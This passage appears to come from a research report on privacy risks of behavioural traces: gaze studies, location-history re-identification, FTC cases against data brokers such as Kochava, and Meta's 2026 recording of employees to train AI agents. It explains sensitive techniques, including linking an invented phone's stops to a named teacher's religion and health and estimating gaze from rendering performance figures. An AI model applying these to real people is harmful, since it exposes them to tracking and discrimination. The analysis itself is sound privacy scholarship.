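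Gaze reveals more if the tracker also knows what was on the screen. Without that information, a long fixation near the top left could be on a face, a headline or an empty corner. Elfares and colleagues tested this with 100 participants and 1,000 images, about half of which showed something private, such as a credit card or a medical record. They trained models to identify what kind of private information an image contained. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best scores were 42 from gaze alone, 66 from the image alone and 93 from both together.

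The participants also rated each image from very private to very safe. The best model using gaze alone predicted whether someone had found an image private with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Elfares and colleagues call this test "person-independent", but every participant also had data in the training set, so accuracy could be lower for a new user. The best model using both gaze and the image was right 97% of the time. However, the training data may have included other people's ratings of the same images, which would help a model given the image regardless of what the gaze data added.

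An app already has data on what it is displaying, so it can easily combine this with data on the user's eye and head movements. But methods that worked with pictures chosen by a researcher may not work while someone plays a game or reads the news.

### Personality

In *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits*, Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues (2018) tracked eye movements outside the laboratory. They fitted 50 students and staff at an Australian university with a head-mounted tracker, gave them five dollars each and asked them to walk around campus for about ten minutes and buy something. The participants then filled in questionnaires measuring the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The recordings of 42 people were good enough to use.

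For each trait, the researchers divided people into low, medium and high scorers, with about a third in each group. They trained a random forest on 207 features of the eye movements, including how often people blinked and which sequences of saccades they made, and tested it on people it had not seen. Guessing would score about 33%. The model scored 48.6% for extraversion, 45.9% for agreeableness, 43.1% for conscientiousness and 40.3% for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. For openness to experience it scored 30.8%, slightly worse than guessing. (These are F1 scores, which are usually close to the share of correct guesses when the groups are equal in size.)

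Hoppe and colleagues describe the four successful predictions as reliable because their margins of error stay above chance. But they calculated those margins by training the model 100 times on the same 42 people, so the margins show how much the scores depend on luck in training, not how much they might change with 42 different people. The model made about six more correct guesses than chance for extraversion, and about three more for neuroticism. The researchers say the predictions are not yet accurate enough for practical use.

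In *AI can see you* (2024), Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues largely repeated the study. They recorded 30 Russian teenagers visiting an interactive museum and calculated the same 207 features. They then tested eight kinds of model on eight traits and three versions of the recording. Only 45 of the 192 combinations beat chance, with scores between 34% and 48%. The random forest, the method Hoppe and colleagues had used, beat chance in 4 of its 24 attempts. Tsigeman and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a trait as consistently predicted if two of the eight models beat chance.

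A larger study, *Twenty seconds of visual behaviour on social media gives insight into personality* (Woods, Luo and colleagues, 2022), tracked the eyes of 180 students as they scrolled through their own Facebook feeds. From 20 seconds of data, a model placed 49.4% of them in the correct third for extraversion, while always guessing the largest group would have been correct for 40.6%. The model used only general measures of eye movement, such as the length of fixations, and no information about what was on the page.

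For conscientiousness, the best model also used data on which kinds of content the students had looked at, and it was right for 42.8% of them. A model that used only what was on the page, with no gaze data, was right for 40.0%. Most of that small success may therefore have come from the content of the students' Facebook feeds rather than from the gaze data.

In *The way we look at an image or a webpage*, Le Bras, Allibe and Doré-Mazars (2024) looked for correlations between personality and eye movement in 91 people, rather than trying to predict anyone's personality. They found that conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism were related to all their measures of eye movement, while extraversion, the trait predicted most successfully in two of the other studies, was related to none.

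| Trait | Hoppe and colleagues, campus errand (chance: 33%) | Tsigeman and colleagues, museum visit | Woods and colleagues, Facebook (largest group) | Le Bras and colleagues, images and web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 40.3% | Predicted | 35.6% (35.0%) | Correlated |
| Extraversion | 48.6% | Predicted | 49.4% (40.6%) | Not correlated |
| Openness | 30.8% | Predicted | 41.7% (40.0%) | Not correlated |
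| Agreeableness | 45.9% | Predicted | 38.9% (38.9%) | Correlated |
| Conscientiousness | 43.1% | Not predicted | 42.8% (36.1%) | Correlated |

None of the five traits was detected in all four studies, possibly because different situations bring out different traits. Even if that is right, a company would have to find out which situations reveal which traits before it could use the method, and the gains so far are small.

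Laboratory studies have reported much higher scores. Tsigeman and colleagues cite several that reached 70% to 90%, including one by Berkovsky and colleagues that averaged 85% across 16 traits. That study showed all participants the same emotional pictures and videos, which, as Woods and colleagues point out, makes it reasonable to attribute differences in eye movement to the viewers. When people look at different things, much of the variation in their eye movements comes from what they are looking at.

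### Sexual interest

Research on pupils and sexual orientation began in the 1960s, when Hess and colleagues showed pictures of nude men and women to five heterosexual and five gay men. The pupils of nine of the ten widened more for the sex they preferred. *The Eyes Have It* (Rieger and Savin-Williams, 2012) reports that most of the men had some connection with the investigators, which could have affected the result.

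Rieger and Savin-Williams also describe a Canadian government programme from the 1950s to the 1970s that tried to use pupil size to detect gay people, whom the government considered a national risk. It never worked properly, partly because the pictures varied in brightness and the experimenters measured changes of less than a millimetre by hand.

In a much better experiment, the two researchers showed 165 men and 160 women sexually explicit videos of one man or one woman at a time. The participants watched in a dimly lit room with their heads resting on a mount, and the researchers compared their pupil size with its size during a film of landscapes. The correlation between pupil response and stated orientation was 0.57 for men and 0.47 for women, so pupil response accounted for about a third of the variation in stated orientation among men and a fifth among women.

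Where people looked was a much better clue. When a male and a female video played side by side, the share of time people spent looking at each correlated with their orientation at 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women. Someone with a gaze log could use this measure without pupil data, as long as they knew which video was on which side. However, people can control where they look, and these volunteers had little reason to hide their orientation because they had already stated it.

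The researchers also made sure that gay and bisexual people were well represented. Only a third of the men described themselves as exclusively or mostly straight. In the general population, where most men are straight, the test would be wrong about a larger share of the men it flagged as gay or bisexual.

In *Measurement of Sexual Interests with Pupillary Responses* (2021), Attard-Johnson, Vasilev and colleagues combined 19 studies to measure how much more people's pupils widened for one sex than for the other. The average difference for heterosexual men was 0.26 or 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model, though results varied widely between studies. The average was slightly under 0.3 for gay men, and there was no reliable difference for heterosexual women. The researchers say that directly measuring genital arousal in heterosexual men typically gives a difference of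 about 1.0.

All 19 studies used images or videos that the researchers selected, so the studies don't show that data from a headset could reveal someone's orientation during an ordinary game. An app could deliberately show its users suitable pictures, but it would have to control the brightness or measure the pupil's response to light.

Even forensic tests, in which the examiner controls what people see, have mixed results. *Assessing paedophilic sexual preferences in child sexual offenders using eye-tracking methods* (Mens, Masthoff and colleagues, 2026) combined five studies of people diagnosed with paedophilia and convicted of offences against children. They looked at images of children sooner than the comparison groups did, but the time spent looking did not differ significantly between the groups.

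### Body weight and diagnosis

Inferring body weight from gaze relies on the idea that overweight people pay more attention to food. *Food and body-related attentional biases in children and adolescents*, a systematic review, describes three eye-tracking studies. In two, overweight or obese children and teenagers looked at pictures of food longer than others did, and the third showed no significant difference.

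Results from other research are just as inconsistent. *Attentional Processing of Food Cues in Overweight and Obese Individuals* reports that overweight people noticed high-calorie food faster in several studies, but that in some they then looked away from it sooner. *Spatiotemporal profile of altered neural reactivity to food images in obesity*, a study of brain responses, cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found no difference between obese and normal-weight people on attention tasks, including eye tracking. *Food Captures Attention, but Not the Eyes* (Pimpini, Kochs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the same person may attend to the taste of food at one moment and its calories at another, which could have opposite effects on their gaze. Group studies haven't shown a consistent direction for the effect, so they provide little basis for guessing one person's weight from their gaze.

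The 2020 review *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* also says that some eye measurements can help diagnose illness. A clinic testing a child for autism, for example, can choose what the child watches and compare the result with a specialist's diagnosis. Close agreement would support using the test in clinics, but a headset maker would still need evidence that the method worked with games and films the wearer had chosen.

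### Recognising a person

Identification is far more successful. Nair and colleagues identified headset players with a 94% success rate among 55,541 people, partly because a headset's height above the floor depends on the wearer's height, and hand positions depend on arm length.

Eye movements are also distinctive. Woods and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 young adults by Bargary and colleagues, which found that each person's eye movements formed a recognisable pattern that was stable over time. Some login systems use these patterns, but Khan and colleagues' audit found that the systems' outputs also contain clues to a person's sex.

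Later research has combined several kinds of headset data. BehaVR, a study cited in *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026), found that combinations of sensor readings, including gaze, can single out users. *EyeSpy* also cites Aziz and colleagues, who found that protecting only some of the data may leave people exposed through the rest. Hiding someone's gaze therefore does little to prevent identification if the app still receives their head and hand movements.

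It is easier to identify a person from eye and head movements than to infer a trait such as extraversion. An eye movement habit indicates extraversion only if it is common among extraverts and rare among other people, but any habit that recurs whenever a person is recorded can help identify them, even if it indicates nothing else about them. Sixteen independent yes-or-no habits would give 65,536 combinations, enough for each of Nair and colleagues' players to have a different one. Real habits overlap and vary from day to day, so a model needs more than sixteen.

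Hoppe and colleagues' model did worse than chance at predicting openness from eye movements during a campus errand, yet its guesses from the first and second halves of each person's walk correlated at 0.64. The guesses apparently reflected something stable in how each person's eyes moved that was unrelated to openness. Some of this stability may have come from how the tracker sat on the person's head, since both halves came from the same outing.

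Even if a company can't reliably infer a customer's age or purchases from eye movements, it can look them up once it links an anonymous headset trace to the customer's name.

### Adding noise to gaze data

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record in the data behind it. Software usually enforces the limit by adding random noise to the result. Someone who sees the result should then find it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the data. For any possible result, the rule is:

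probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

The same limit applies when the two sides are swapped. The number ε (epsilon), known as the privacy budget, sets the strength of the protection. If an attacker starts with even odds on whether the record was included, seeing the result can raise their chance of being right to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

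Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes the results less precise. Suppose a company wants to publish the average fixation length of 100 users, and each user's figure lies between 100 and 400 milliseconds. Changing one user's figure can move the average by at most 3 milliseconds. With the most common kind of noise and an ε of 1, the published average would typically be off by about 3 milliseconds, which hardly matters. If the company released one user's figure with the same protection, the typical error would be 300 milliseconds, as large as the whole range. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about many people much better than an app that needs to know where one person is looking.

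Gaze data is also harder to protect with noise than a table of unrelated records, because successive readings are so similar. The eye stays almost still during a fixation, so a tracker that takes 60 readings a second records nearly the same position repeatedly. If software adds fresh noise to each reading, an attacker can average 16 of them, just over a quarter of a second of data, and cut the noise to about a quarter of its original level. The privacy budgets also add up, so 16 readings of the same position, each released with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 1.6. This raises the limit on the attacker's chance of being right from 52.5% to 83%.

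Bozkir and colleagues describe newer methods that account for these correlations. They report that these methods must add a lot of noise to the data but can still leave it useful. They also report that people in a study by Li and colleagues enjoyed a virtual experience even while software protected their gaze data in real time. David-John and colleagues found that recording gaze less often and less precisely also made people harder to identify.

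Elfares and colleagues propose adjusting ε to how private each person considers what they are looking at. They would estimate this from the person's gaze, to avoid interrupting them with questions. But the system would have to analyse gaze data to protect privacy, and its estimates from gaze alone were not very accurate.

### Limiting what apps receive

A headset can also keep most gaze data away from apps. On Apple's Vision Pro, the system tracks the wearer's eyes and sends an app only the item the wearer has selected, such as a button. The app does not receive data showing that the wearer looked at an advertisement for three seconds before pressing "close". This resembles the restriction that Liebling and Preibusch proposed in 2014.

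Other headsets restrict gaze data less. Maynard and colleagues report that the Meta Quest Pro and Varjo XR-4 can give apps a fairly raw stream of it, subject to permission prompts or system settings. Apps on Samsung's Galaxy XR request either coarse or fine eye tracking. Telling apps only which item a person selected protects that person's gaze data from app developers, but the headset's maker still handles the full stream.

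It may not protect them completely from developers either. To save computing power, many headsets draw only the area the wearer is looking at in full detail, a technique called foveated rendering. The headset's workload therefore depends partly on where the wearer looks, and apps can normally read performance figures that reflect this. Maynard and colleagues showed that an app could use these figures to estimate gaze without access to the eye tracker.

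On the Quest Pro and XR-4, Maynard and colleagues' gaze estimates were off by about 3 to 4 degrees in each direction, only slightly worse than the 2 to 3 degrees typical of a headset's own tracker. Two degrees is roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. The estimates are accurate enough to tell which large object or advertisement someone is looking at, but not which word. The method does not measure pupils. The researchers did not test it on the Vision Pro, although they say that headset has the features that make the leak possible. They also did not try to infer anything about the wearers from the recovered gaze.

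They also built software to detect apps doing this, and it worked almost perfectly in their tests. A headset maker could limit the performance figures too, but developers use them to keep their apps running smoothly. A rule on gaze access therefore has to cover more than permission to use the eye tracker.

Steil, Koelle and colleagues (*PrivacEye*, 2019) designed a mechanical shutter for camera glasses that covers the outward-facing camera in sensitive situations. Software closes the shutter based on the video and the wearer's eye movements, then reopens it based on eye movements alone. They developed the system with about 70 hours of everyday recordings from 17 people, who marked the moments when a camera would be inappropriate. The shutter protects bystanders and hides what the wearer is looking at, but the eye camera keeps recording.

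### What people object to

In a survey by Bozkir and colleagues, people in the United States and Germany were much less comfortable with an app inferring their identity or sexual preference than their stress or alertness. The fear of being identified is well founded, but the evidence that gaze reveals sexual preference in ordinary use is weak.

Respondents were also less comfortable if other people could see the data than if only software used it. They often preferred a short storage period, but their concern did not rise consistently with longer ones. Concern was higher in Germany than in the United States. It was about the same for augmented reality glasses as for phones, which suggests that people were reacting to the inferences rather than to an unfamiliar device.

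Bozkir and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Steil and colleagues, in which people were comfortable sharing eye-tracking data for hands-free control and the early detection of disease. Respondents would agree to share it only for research or if a government health agency co-owned the data.

People also disagree about what is private. In the Gaze3P study, one participant consistently rated pictures that revealed political opinions as private, while another rated them as safe to share. A single default setting would either expose the first person or restrict the second unnecessarily.

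## What location histories reveal

A location history usually reveals more than a cursor or gaze trace, because anyone can look up what is at each place a person stopped. A week of stops is often enough to find someone's home and workplace, and it may also show where they worship or see a doctor. People's routines differ so much that a few known places and times can be enough to pick one history out of millions. It is much harder to infer attributes that aren't tied to a place, such as age and sex, from movement.

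### How devices record positions

A phone's satellite receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and is usually accurate to a few metres outdoors. Indoors, the phone can look up nearby Wi-Fi networks in a database of their locations. The mobile operator has a rougher record of the phone's position, because it has to know which mast the phone is using. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye analysed an operator's records in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). In those records, the mast placed a phone within an area of about one square kilometre.

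Apps can request a phone's location, and many send it to advertising companies along with the phone's advertising ID, a code the operating system assigns so advertisers can recognise the device. Connected cars send their locations to the manufacturer.

*ISAC Privacy* (Günlü, Tomasin and colleagues, 2026) explains that sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks could work like radar, locating people and objects from the way they reflect the network's radio signals. Such networks could record people's locations even when they leave their phones at home.

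### Reading a week of stops

A raw location log contains too many points to read, so software first groups them into stops. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) did this with a week of phone data from March 2024 for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, China. The software merged consecutive points within 150 metres of each other into one stop, then looked for a known place, such as a shop or a school, within 50 metres. It found one for 90.8% of the stops, typically about 10 metres away.

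Suppose the same process produces this week for an invented phone:

| Stop | When the phone was there | What a map shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every night, about 22:30 to 07:00 | A house in Mill Lane |
| B | Monday to Friday, about 08:00 to 16:00 | A primary school |
| C | Friday, 12:50 to 13:35 | A mosque near the school |
| D | Wednesday, 16:40 to 17:50 | A cancer clinic |

The house where a phone stays overnight is probably its owner's home, and data brokers use the same reasoning. According to the FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Kochava, an Idaho broker, the company told customers that it located a home by looking at where a device rested between 10pm and 6am, excluding known business addresses.

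Wang and colleagues' data included each resident's recorded home, which allows a rough check on guessing where people live from where they go most often. For 71.4% of people, the neighbourhood they visited most often was the one where they were recorded as living. Some of the others may have moved or spent more time at work than at home. When the researchers shuffled the records between people, the share of matches fell to 0.2%.

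A phone that spends eight hours a day at a primary school probably belongs to someone who works there. If it spends its nights at a house in Mill Lane where a public register lists two adults, and the school's website names one of them as a teacher, the phone can be linked to that teacher. A Friday stop at a mosque suggests that the teacher is Muslim, and a Wednesday stop at a cancer clinic suggests that they may have cancer.

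The last two guesses are less certain than the first two. The teacher could have been driving a friend to the clinic, and one visit to a mosque could have been for a meeting. More weeks of data would help, since a person who goes to the mosque every Friday is unlikely to be there by chance.

None of these guesses requires a trained model, whereas guessing someone's age or sex from cursor movement does. Finding someone's home requires only timestamped locations and a map. A different mouse can make a cursor model less accurate, but a visit to a clinic is recognizable whichever phone recorded it.

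### From a unique trace to a name

People remain easy to tell apart in location records after their names are removed. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues analysed the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them.

So few points are enough because each one rules out most people. Suppose one person in 100 was near a given mast during a given hour. If four such points were unrelated, only one person in 100 million would match them all. Real points are related, because neighbours often work in the same part of town, but people's movements still vary enough to tell most of them apart.

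Privacy researchers measure a dataset's unicity, the share of people in it who can be singled out using a given number of random points. Critics objected that unicity is high only because the datasets are small, since a larger population should contain more people with similar movements. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

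Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this objection on three months of records from one million people. Three points singled out 98% of a sample of 100,000 people and 93% of the full million. Four points singled out 98% of the full million. The researchers then modeled how often people make calls, at what hours and from how many places, and used the model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of a population of 60 million.

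That estimate depends on the model, so the researchers also calculated a minimum that doesn't. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that unicity falls more slowly as a dataset grows. A straight line that continues the fall measured near one million people therefore gives a minimum for larger datasets. For four points, the line drops by about 1.3 percentage points for each additional million people and reaches 22% at 60 million. For five points, the minimum is 87%.

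Even the lower figure, 22%, is far above El Emam's estimate. Farzanehfar and colleagues also explain that his estimate was so low because the method treats everyone in the large dataset as either unique or an exact double of one other person, which always gives the lowest possible answer. When they applied the method to their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

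A better objection is that a trace nobody else shares is still only a string of places until someone connects it to a person. The studies of unicity assume that the attacker already knows the four points, so the 95% figure does not show that a stranger could name 95% of the people in the file.

But other records often supply the missing points. Farzanehfar and colleagues mention tweets tagged with a location and online check-ins. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how, after New York taxi records became public, people traced celebrities' journeys using paparazzi photographs that showed the cabs' ID numbers. A former partner or a colleague may already know four points, and could use them to find out where the person went the rest of the year.

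Home and work addresses are easier to obtain and nearly as useful. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study by Zang and colleagues in which an attacker who knew people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two masts each person used most. The figure depends heavily on the data. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes an analysis of US census data in which home and workplace together singled out only 5% of people. In Thees and colleagues' Swiss experiment, the AI agents used precise coordinates and public web pages to name 42% of the volunteers.

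Anyone who buys location data from a broker may not have to work out whose it is. The FTC alleges that Kochava sold a separate product linking advertising IDs to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, and claimed that it covered more than 300 million people in the United States. Resetting an advertising ID is supposed to protect its owner's privacy, but according to the complaint Kochava linked several IDs to the same person, so a reset might not help.

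### Income, illness and friendships

Farzanehfar and colleagues list studies that used location data to predict income, age, sex, personality, sleeping hours and friendships. Wang and colleagues' data give a good idea of how much the pattern of movement contributes, because they had these labels for all 5,000 people. They calculated 18 measures of each person's week, such as how far the person travelled, how regular their days were and how often they returned to the same places. They then trained a model to predict four attributes of people it had not seen:

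| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| Income above the median | 0.708 |
| Male | 0.559 |
| Aged 40 or over | 0.555 |
| White-collar job | 0.545 |

Only the result for income is much better than guessing. Leiva and colleagues' model predicted sex better than the location model did, with an AUC of 0.650 from four seconds of cursor movement. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest location data lose much of their advantage when a model receives measurements of movement instead of the places themselves. An analyst who knew which street people lived on could probably estimate their income better than the location model did.

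The income result has a weakness because the income labels came from the company that held the data, not from the residents. If the company estimated some incomes from people's movements or addresses, the model may partly have learned to reproduce those estimates. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Blumenstock and colleagues that predicted poverty and wealth from phone records, but such records can include calls as well as movements.

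The places a person visits reveal far more about their health than the pattern of their movements. Alve's model was poor at detecting depression from phone data, but no model is needed to interpret weekly visits to a dialysis centre. A single visit to a clinic is more ambiguous. Suppose 100 phones are at a clinic one afternoon, and 45 belong to patients, 35 to people accompanying them and 20 to staff. A buyer of the data who assumed that every phone belonged to a patient would be wrong about 55 of them. The buyer could easily exclude the staff, whose phones are there most days, and 45 of the remaining 80 phones (56%) would then belong to patients.

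The same mistake may also harm staff and people who accompany a patient. The FTC points out that Kochava's data could identify medical workers who help perform abortions, as well as women who may have had one.

Overlapping location histories can reveal social ties. Two phones that are at the same address every night probably belong to members of the same household, and Kochava advertised its data for identifying households under the name "household mapping". Two people whose phones show them leaving different homes and meeting at the same restaurant every month are probably friends or relatives. One shared train journey is poor evidence of friendship, because hundreds of strangers also share it.

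### Predicting the next place

A location history can also help predict where someone will go. In July and August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how well a large language model could do this for 1,000 of the Shenzhen residents. The model received each person's movements up to 2 p.m. and had to choose their next stop from a list of 100 places, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

The model was right 5.6% of the time when it had only the movements from that morning and early afternoon. Accuracy rose to 7.1% with one previous day of history, 10.7% with two and 18.5% with six.

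Adding the person's age, sex, occupation and income made no detectable difference to accuracy at any of these history lengths. With six days of history, accuracy was 19.0% with the four facts and 18.5% without them, a difference well within the range of chance. Giving the model another person's details lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points, so it did use the facts.

The language model's success came mostly from people returning to places they had already been. It was right about a third of the time when the next stop was one of those places, but did no better than guessing when the stop was somewhere new. A simple rule that used no language model was right for 33% of all stops. It chose the place the person had visited most often and broke ties by the most recent visit.

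The 18.5% depends on how the researchers made the lists, so it is not a good measure of how predictable people are. The 99 wrong answers were the places closest to where the person was at two o'clock, so the right answer was often the farthest place on the list. Always picking the farthest place would have been right about 62% of the time. When the wrong answers were instead popular places from around the city, the language model's accuracy on a group of 300 people rose from 22% to 64%. The rise from 5.6% to 18.5% is more informative because the lists were the same for every length of history.

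The test also left out people who stayed where they were that afternoon, and it covered one city in one week. Within those limits, it gives companies little reason to ask for customers' age and income to predict their movements. It also means that deleting those facts from a location history does not make the person's next move harder to predict.

### From the app to the buyer

Apps that show advertisements often sell the space in an auction while the page loads. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, explains that each auction sends details about the user, which may include their location, to dozens of possible advertisers. Only the winner is supposed to use the information.

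According to the FTC, the data broker Mobilewalla took part in real-time bidding (RTB) auctions for ad space and kept the data from them even when it lost the bidding. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports that 60% of its location data came from auctions between 2018 and June 2020. Mobilewalla bought other data from brokers.

Kochava got its location data entirely from other brokers, so the people in its files had no dealings with it. Its main feed was an ordinary location log that identified each device by its advertising ID. Kochava said the feed contained about 94 billion rows a month and often located a phone to within 10 metres. The company offered a subscription for $25,000.

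Until about June 2022, anyone with a free account on Amazon's data marketplace could also request a free sample covering the previous seven days. One day of the sample contained about 327 million rows from 62 million devices, roughly five per device. The FTC says that an applicant could give a personal email address, enter "self" as the company and describe the intended use as "business".

FTC staff used this sample to show what a buyer could learn. They found a phone that had been at a women's reproductive health clinic and traced it to a family house. Another phone appeared to have spent the night at a shelter for pregnant young women and new mothers, and others had been at mosques, churches and synagogues. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and Kochava has neither admitted nor denied them, but they describe simple searches of the company's product.

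Some buyers wanted location data for purposes other than advertising. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel sold a tool that listed the phones present at a chosen place and time, and let customers follow a single phone continuously. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that the company's products were used to try to track union organisers. MediaPost reports an allegation that Mobilewalla drew a boundary around the homes of a group of nurses so that a client could recruit them for a competitor.

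Mobilewalla also grouped people by the places they visited. The FTC says the company used visits to pregnancy centres to build lists of pregnant women for advertisers. In June 2020, the company produced a report on people protesting against the killing of George Floyd, including their race and whether they lived in the city where they protested. *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) describes how government agencies also use advertising data to track people.

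Phone companies have been another source of location data. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the telecommunications regulator's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon over how they handled customers' location data, according to Techdirt's *location data* page.

### People who were exposed

The best-documented case of harm to one person involves a Catholic priest in the United States. According to the Kochava complaint, a group used phone location data to identify him by name and show that he had visited places associated with gay people. He had to resign. The complaint does not say that Kochava supplied the data.

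The group had a location trace that included places whose meaning was widely known, and it could link the trace to a name, so it did not need a model that could detect sexual orientation. It could have been wrong about the priest, since people visit such places for many reasons, but an employer might not wait for better evidence.

Harm from advertising is more common and harder to prove. Scaturro and Zenda (2026), in *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, describe Chris McQueen, who had leukaemia and saw advertisements for juice cleanses and other fake cures during visits to the oncologist. McQueen fears that some patients will try these products instead of following medical advice. The timing suggests that location played a part, but McQueen had probably also searched for leukaemia online, which could have led to the same advertisements.

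### What the FTC's cases have changed

The FTC's 2022 lawsuit against Kochava took almost four years. White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* recounts that a judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 because it did not show a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC filed a more detailed complaint, and the court let the case continue in February 2024. The law firm ZwillGen (2024) noted that the judge had paid more attention to the data on names and app use than to the location data.

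The two sides then settled, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) took effect on 25 June 2026. It contains no fine. It forbids Kochava and its subsidiary to sell or share data on visits to these sensitive places:

- medical facilities
- religious organisations
- schools and childcare for minors
- shelters and social services for homeless people or survivors of domestic violence
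- military and federal law enforcement sites

An exception applies when a person has clearly agreed and the data provide a service the person asked for. The companies must also check that people consented to the collection of any location data they buy. They had 90 days to remove identities from older data collected without clear consent, or to make those data non-sensitive. The order lasts ten years.

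Mobilewalla settled sooner, and its order became final on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued finalised order against Mobilewalla*. The FTC banned the company from selling sensitive location data and from collecting data in advertising auctions for any purpose other than bidding. This was the first time the FTC had treated such collection as an unfair practice. Gravy Analytics settled at about the same time, and X-Mode, another broker, had settled earlier, in 2024. The FTC had also acted against InMarket, another location company, according to AdExchanger.

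Each order binds only the company that signed it. Scaturro and Zenda write that little stops other companies from selling the same data, although some states have begun to pass their own limits. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) lists Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia. An order also cannot easily recover data that a broker has already sold. Kochava has to tell its customers from the past two years about the rule on old data, but the order does not bind them.

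### Deleting sensitive places

Deleting visits to sensitive places stops the most direct kind of abuse, since a broker can no longer sell a list of the phones that were at a clinic. It does much less to hide who a person is. In the invented week, removing the mosque and the clinic would still leave the house and the school, the two stops that identified the teacher.

Deleting the stops may also leave a gap in the record. If the phone leaves the school at 12:45 every Friday, appears in the street beside the mosque and then disappears for 45 minutes, a buyer can guess that its owner was in the mosque. To hide the visit, a broker would have to remove some of the surrounding points as well.

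The protection also depends on which places are on the list. The Kochava order does not mention places associated with gay people, so the visits that exposed the priest would not be covered unless the companies chose to add those places. It also omits union offices and political events. The order requires the companies to consider new categories every three months but lets them decide whether to add any. When a building contains both a sensitive place and an ordinary one, such as a clinic above a shop, they may record a visit there as a visit to the shop.

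### Making the data coarser

Coarsening means replacing an exact position with a larger area, such as a postal district. This hides which places a person visited much better than it hides who the person is. A square kilometre of a city may contain a clinic, a mosque, several offices and thousands of homes, so a buyer of the data who knows only the area cannot tell which one a person visited.

The Kochava order exempts location data that are no more precise than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). That circle covers one square kilometre, about the same as the phone-mast areas in Farzanehfar and colleagues' data, where four points were enough to single out 98% of a million people. Exempt data can therefore still single out almost everyone, if they include the time of each stop and keep the same ID for each person throughout.

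Larger areas protect people better, but the benefit shrinks when an attacker knows many of a person's location points. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* tested areas of 2,800 metres on mobile phone records. With four known points, the share of people who were unique fell from 75% to 40%. With eight, it fell only from 80% to 64%. Coarsening worked best against an attacker who knew just the two places a person visited most, reducing the share from 17% to 1%.

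That last result is encouraging because home and work are the places a stranger can most easily look up. Someone who knows the person better could still find their trace, but would learn only roughly where they had been. However, coarse data are useless for many purposes. A city can still use them to plan bus routes, but a navigation app can't use them to give directions.

Some services could collect speeds instead of locations. *Detecting Transportation Mode Using Dense Smartphone GPS Trajectories and Transformer Models* (Zhang, Echchabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that identifies whether someone is walking, cycling or travelling by car, bus or train from their speed alone. It did better than older models in a month-long trial with 348 people. If the phone calculated the speeds and sent only those, an app that estimates carbon emissions could work without receiving an address.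 A long record of speeds might still be distinctive, but a buyer could not look it up on a map.

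## What happened when traces were collected from workers

Employers have used traces to cut pay, question breaks and dismiss staff. In the best-known cases, they relied on simple measures of activity, such as the time since the last key press or barcode scan, rather than on inferences about personality or mood. In 2026 Meta collected much more detailed records from its US employees to train AI, and left some of those records accessible to the whole company. Studies of monitoring in general have found slightly more stress and, on average, almost no change in performance.

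### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta announced that it was installing software on its US employees' work computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), was meant to train AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. These agents still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta said that safeguards would protect sensitive content and that it would not use the data for any other purpose (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). A spokesperson, Andy Stone, ruled out using the data in performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*.

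Meta employees could not opt out. When someone asked about it, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The software could also record what employees did in Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone worried about this avoid checking personal email at work.

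The announcement came the same week Meta confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave another 6,000 jobs unfilled. In a memo, Bosworth looked forward to agents that would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. Many employees concluded that they were helping to train their replacements.

### More data than staff expected

By late May, the programme covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. Some employees complained that the programme had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

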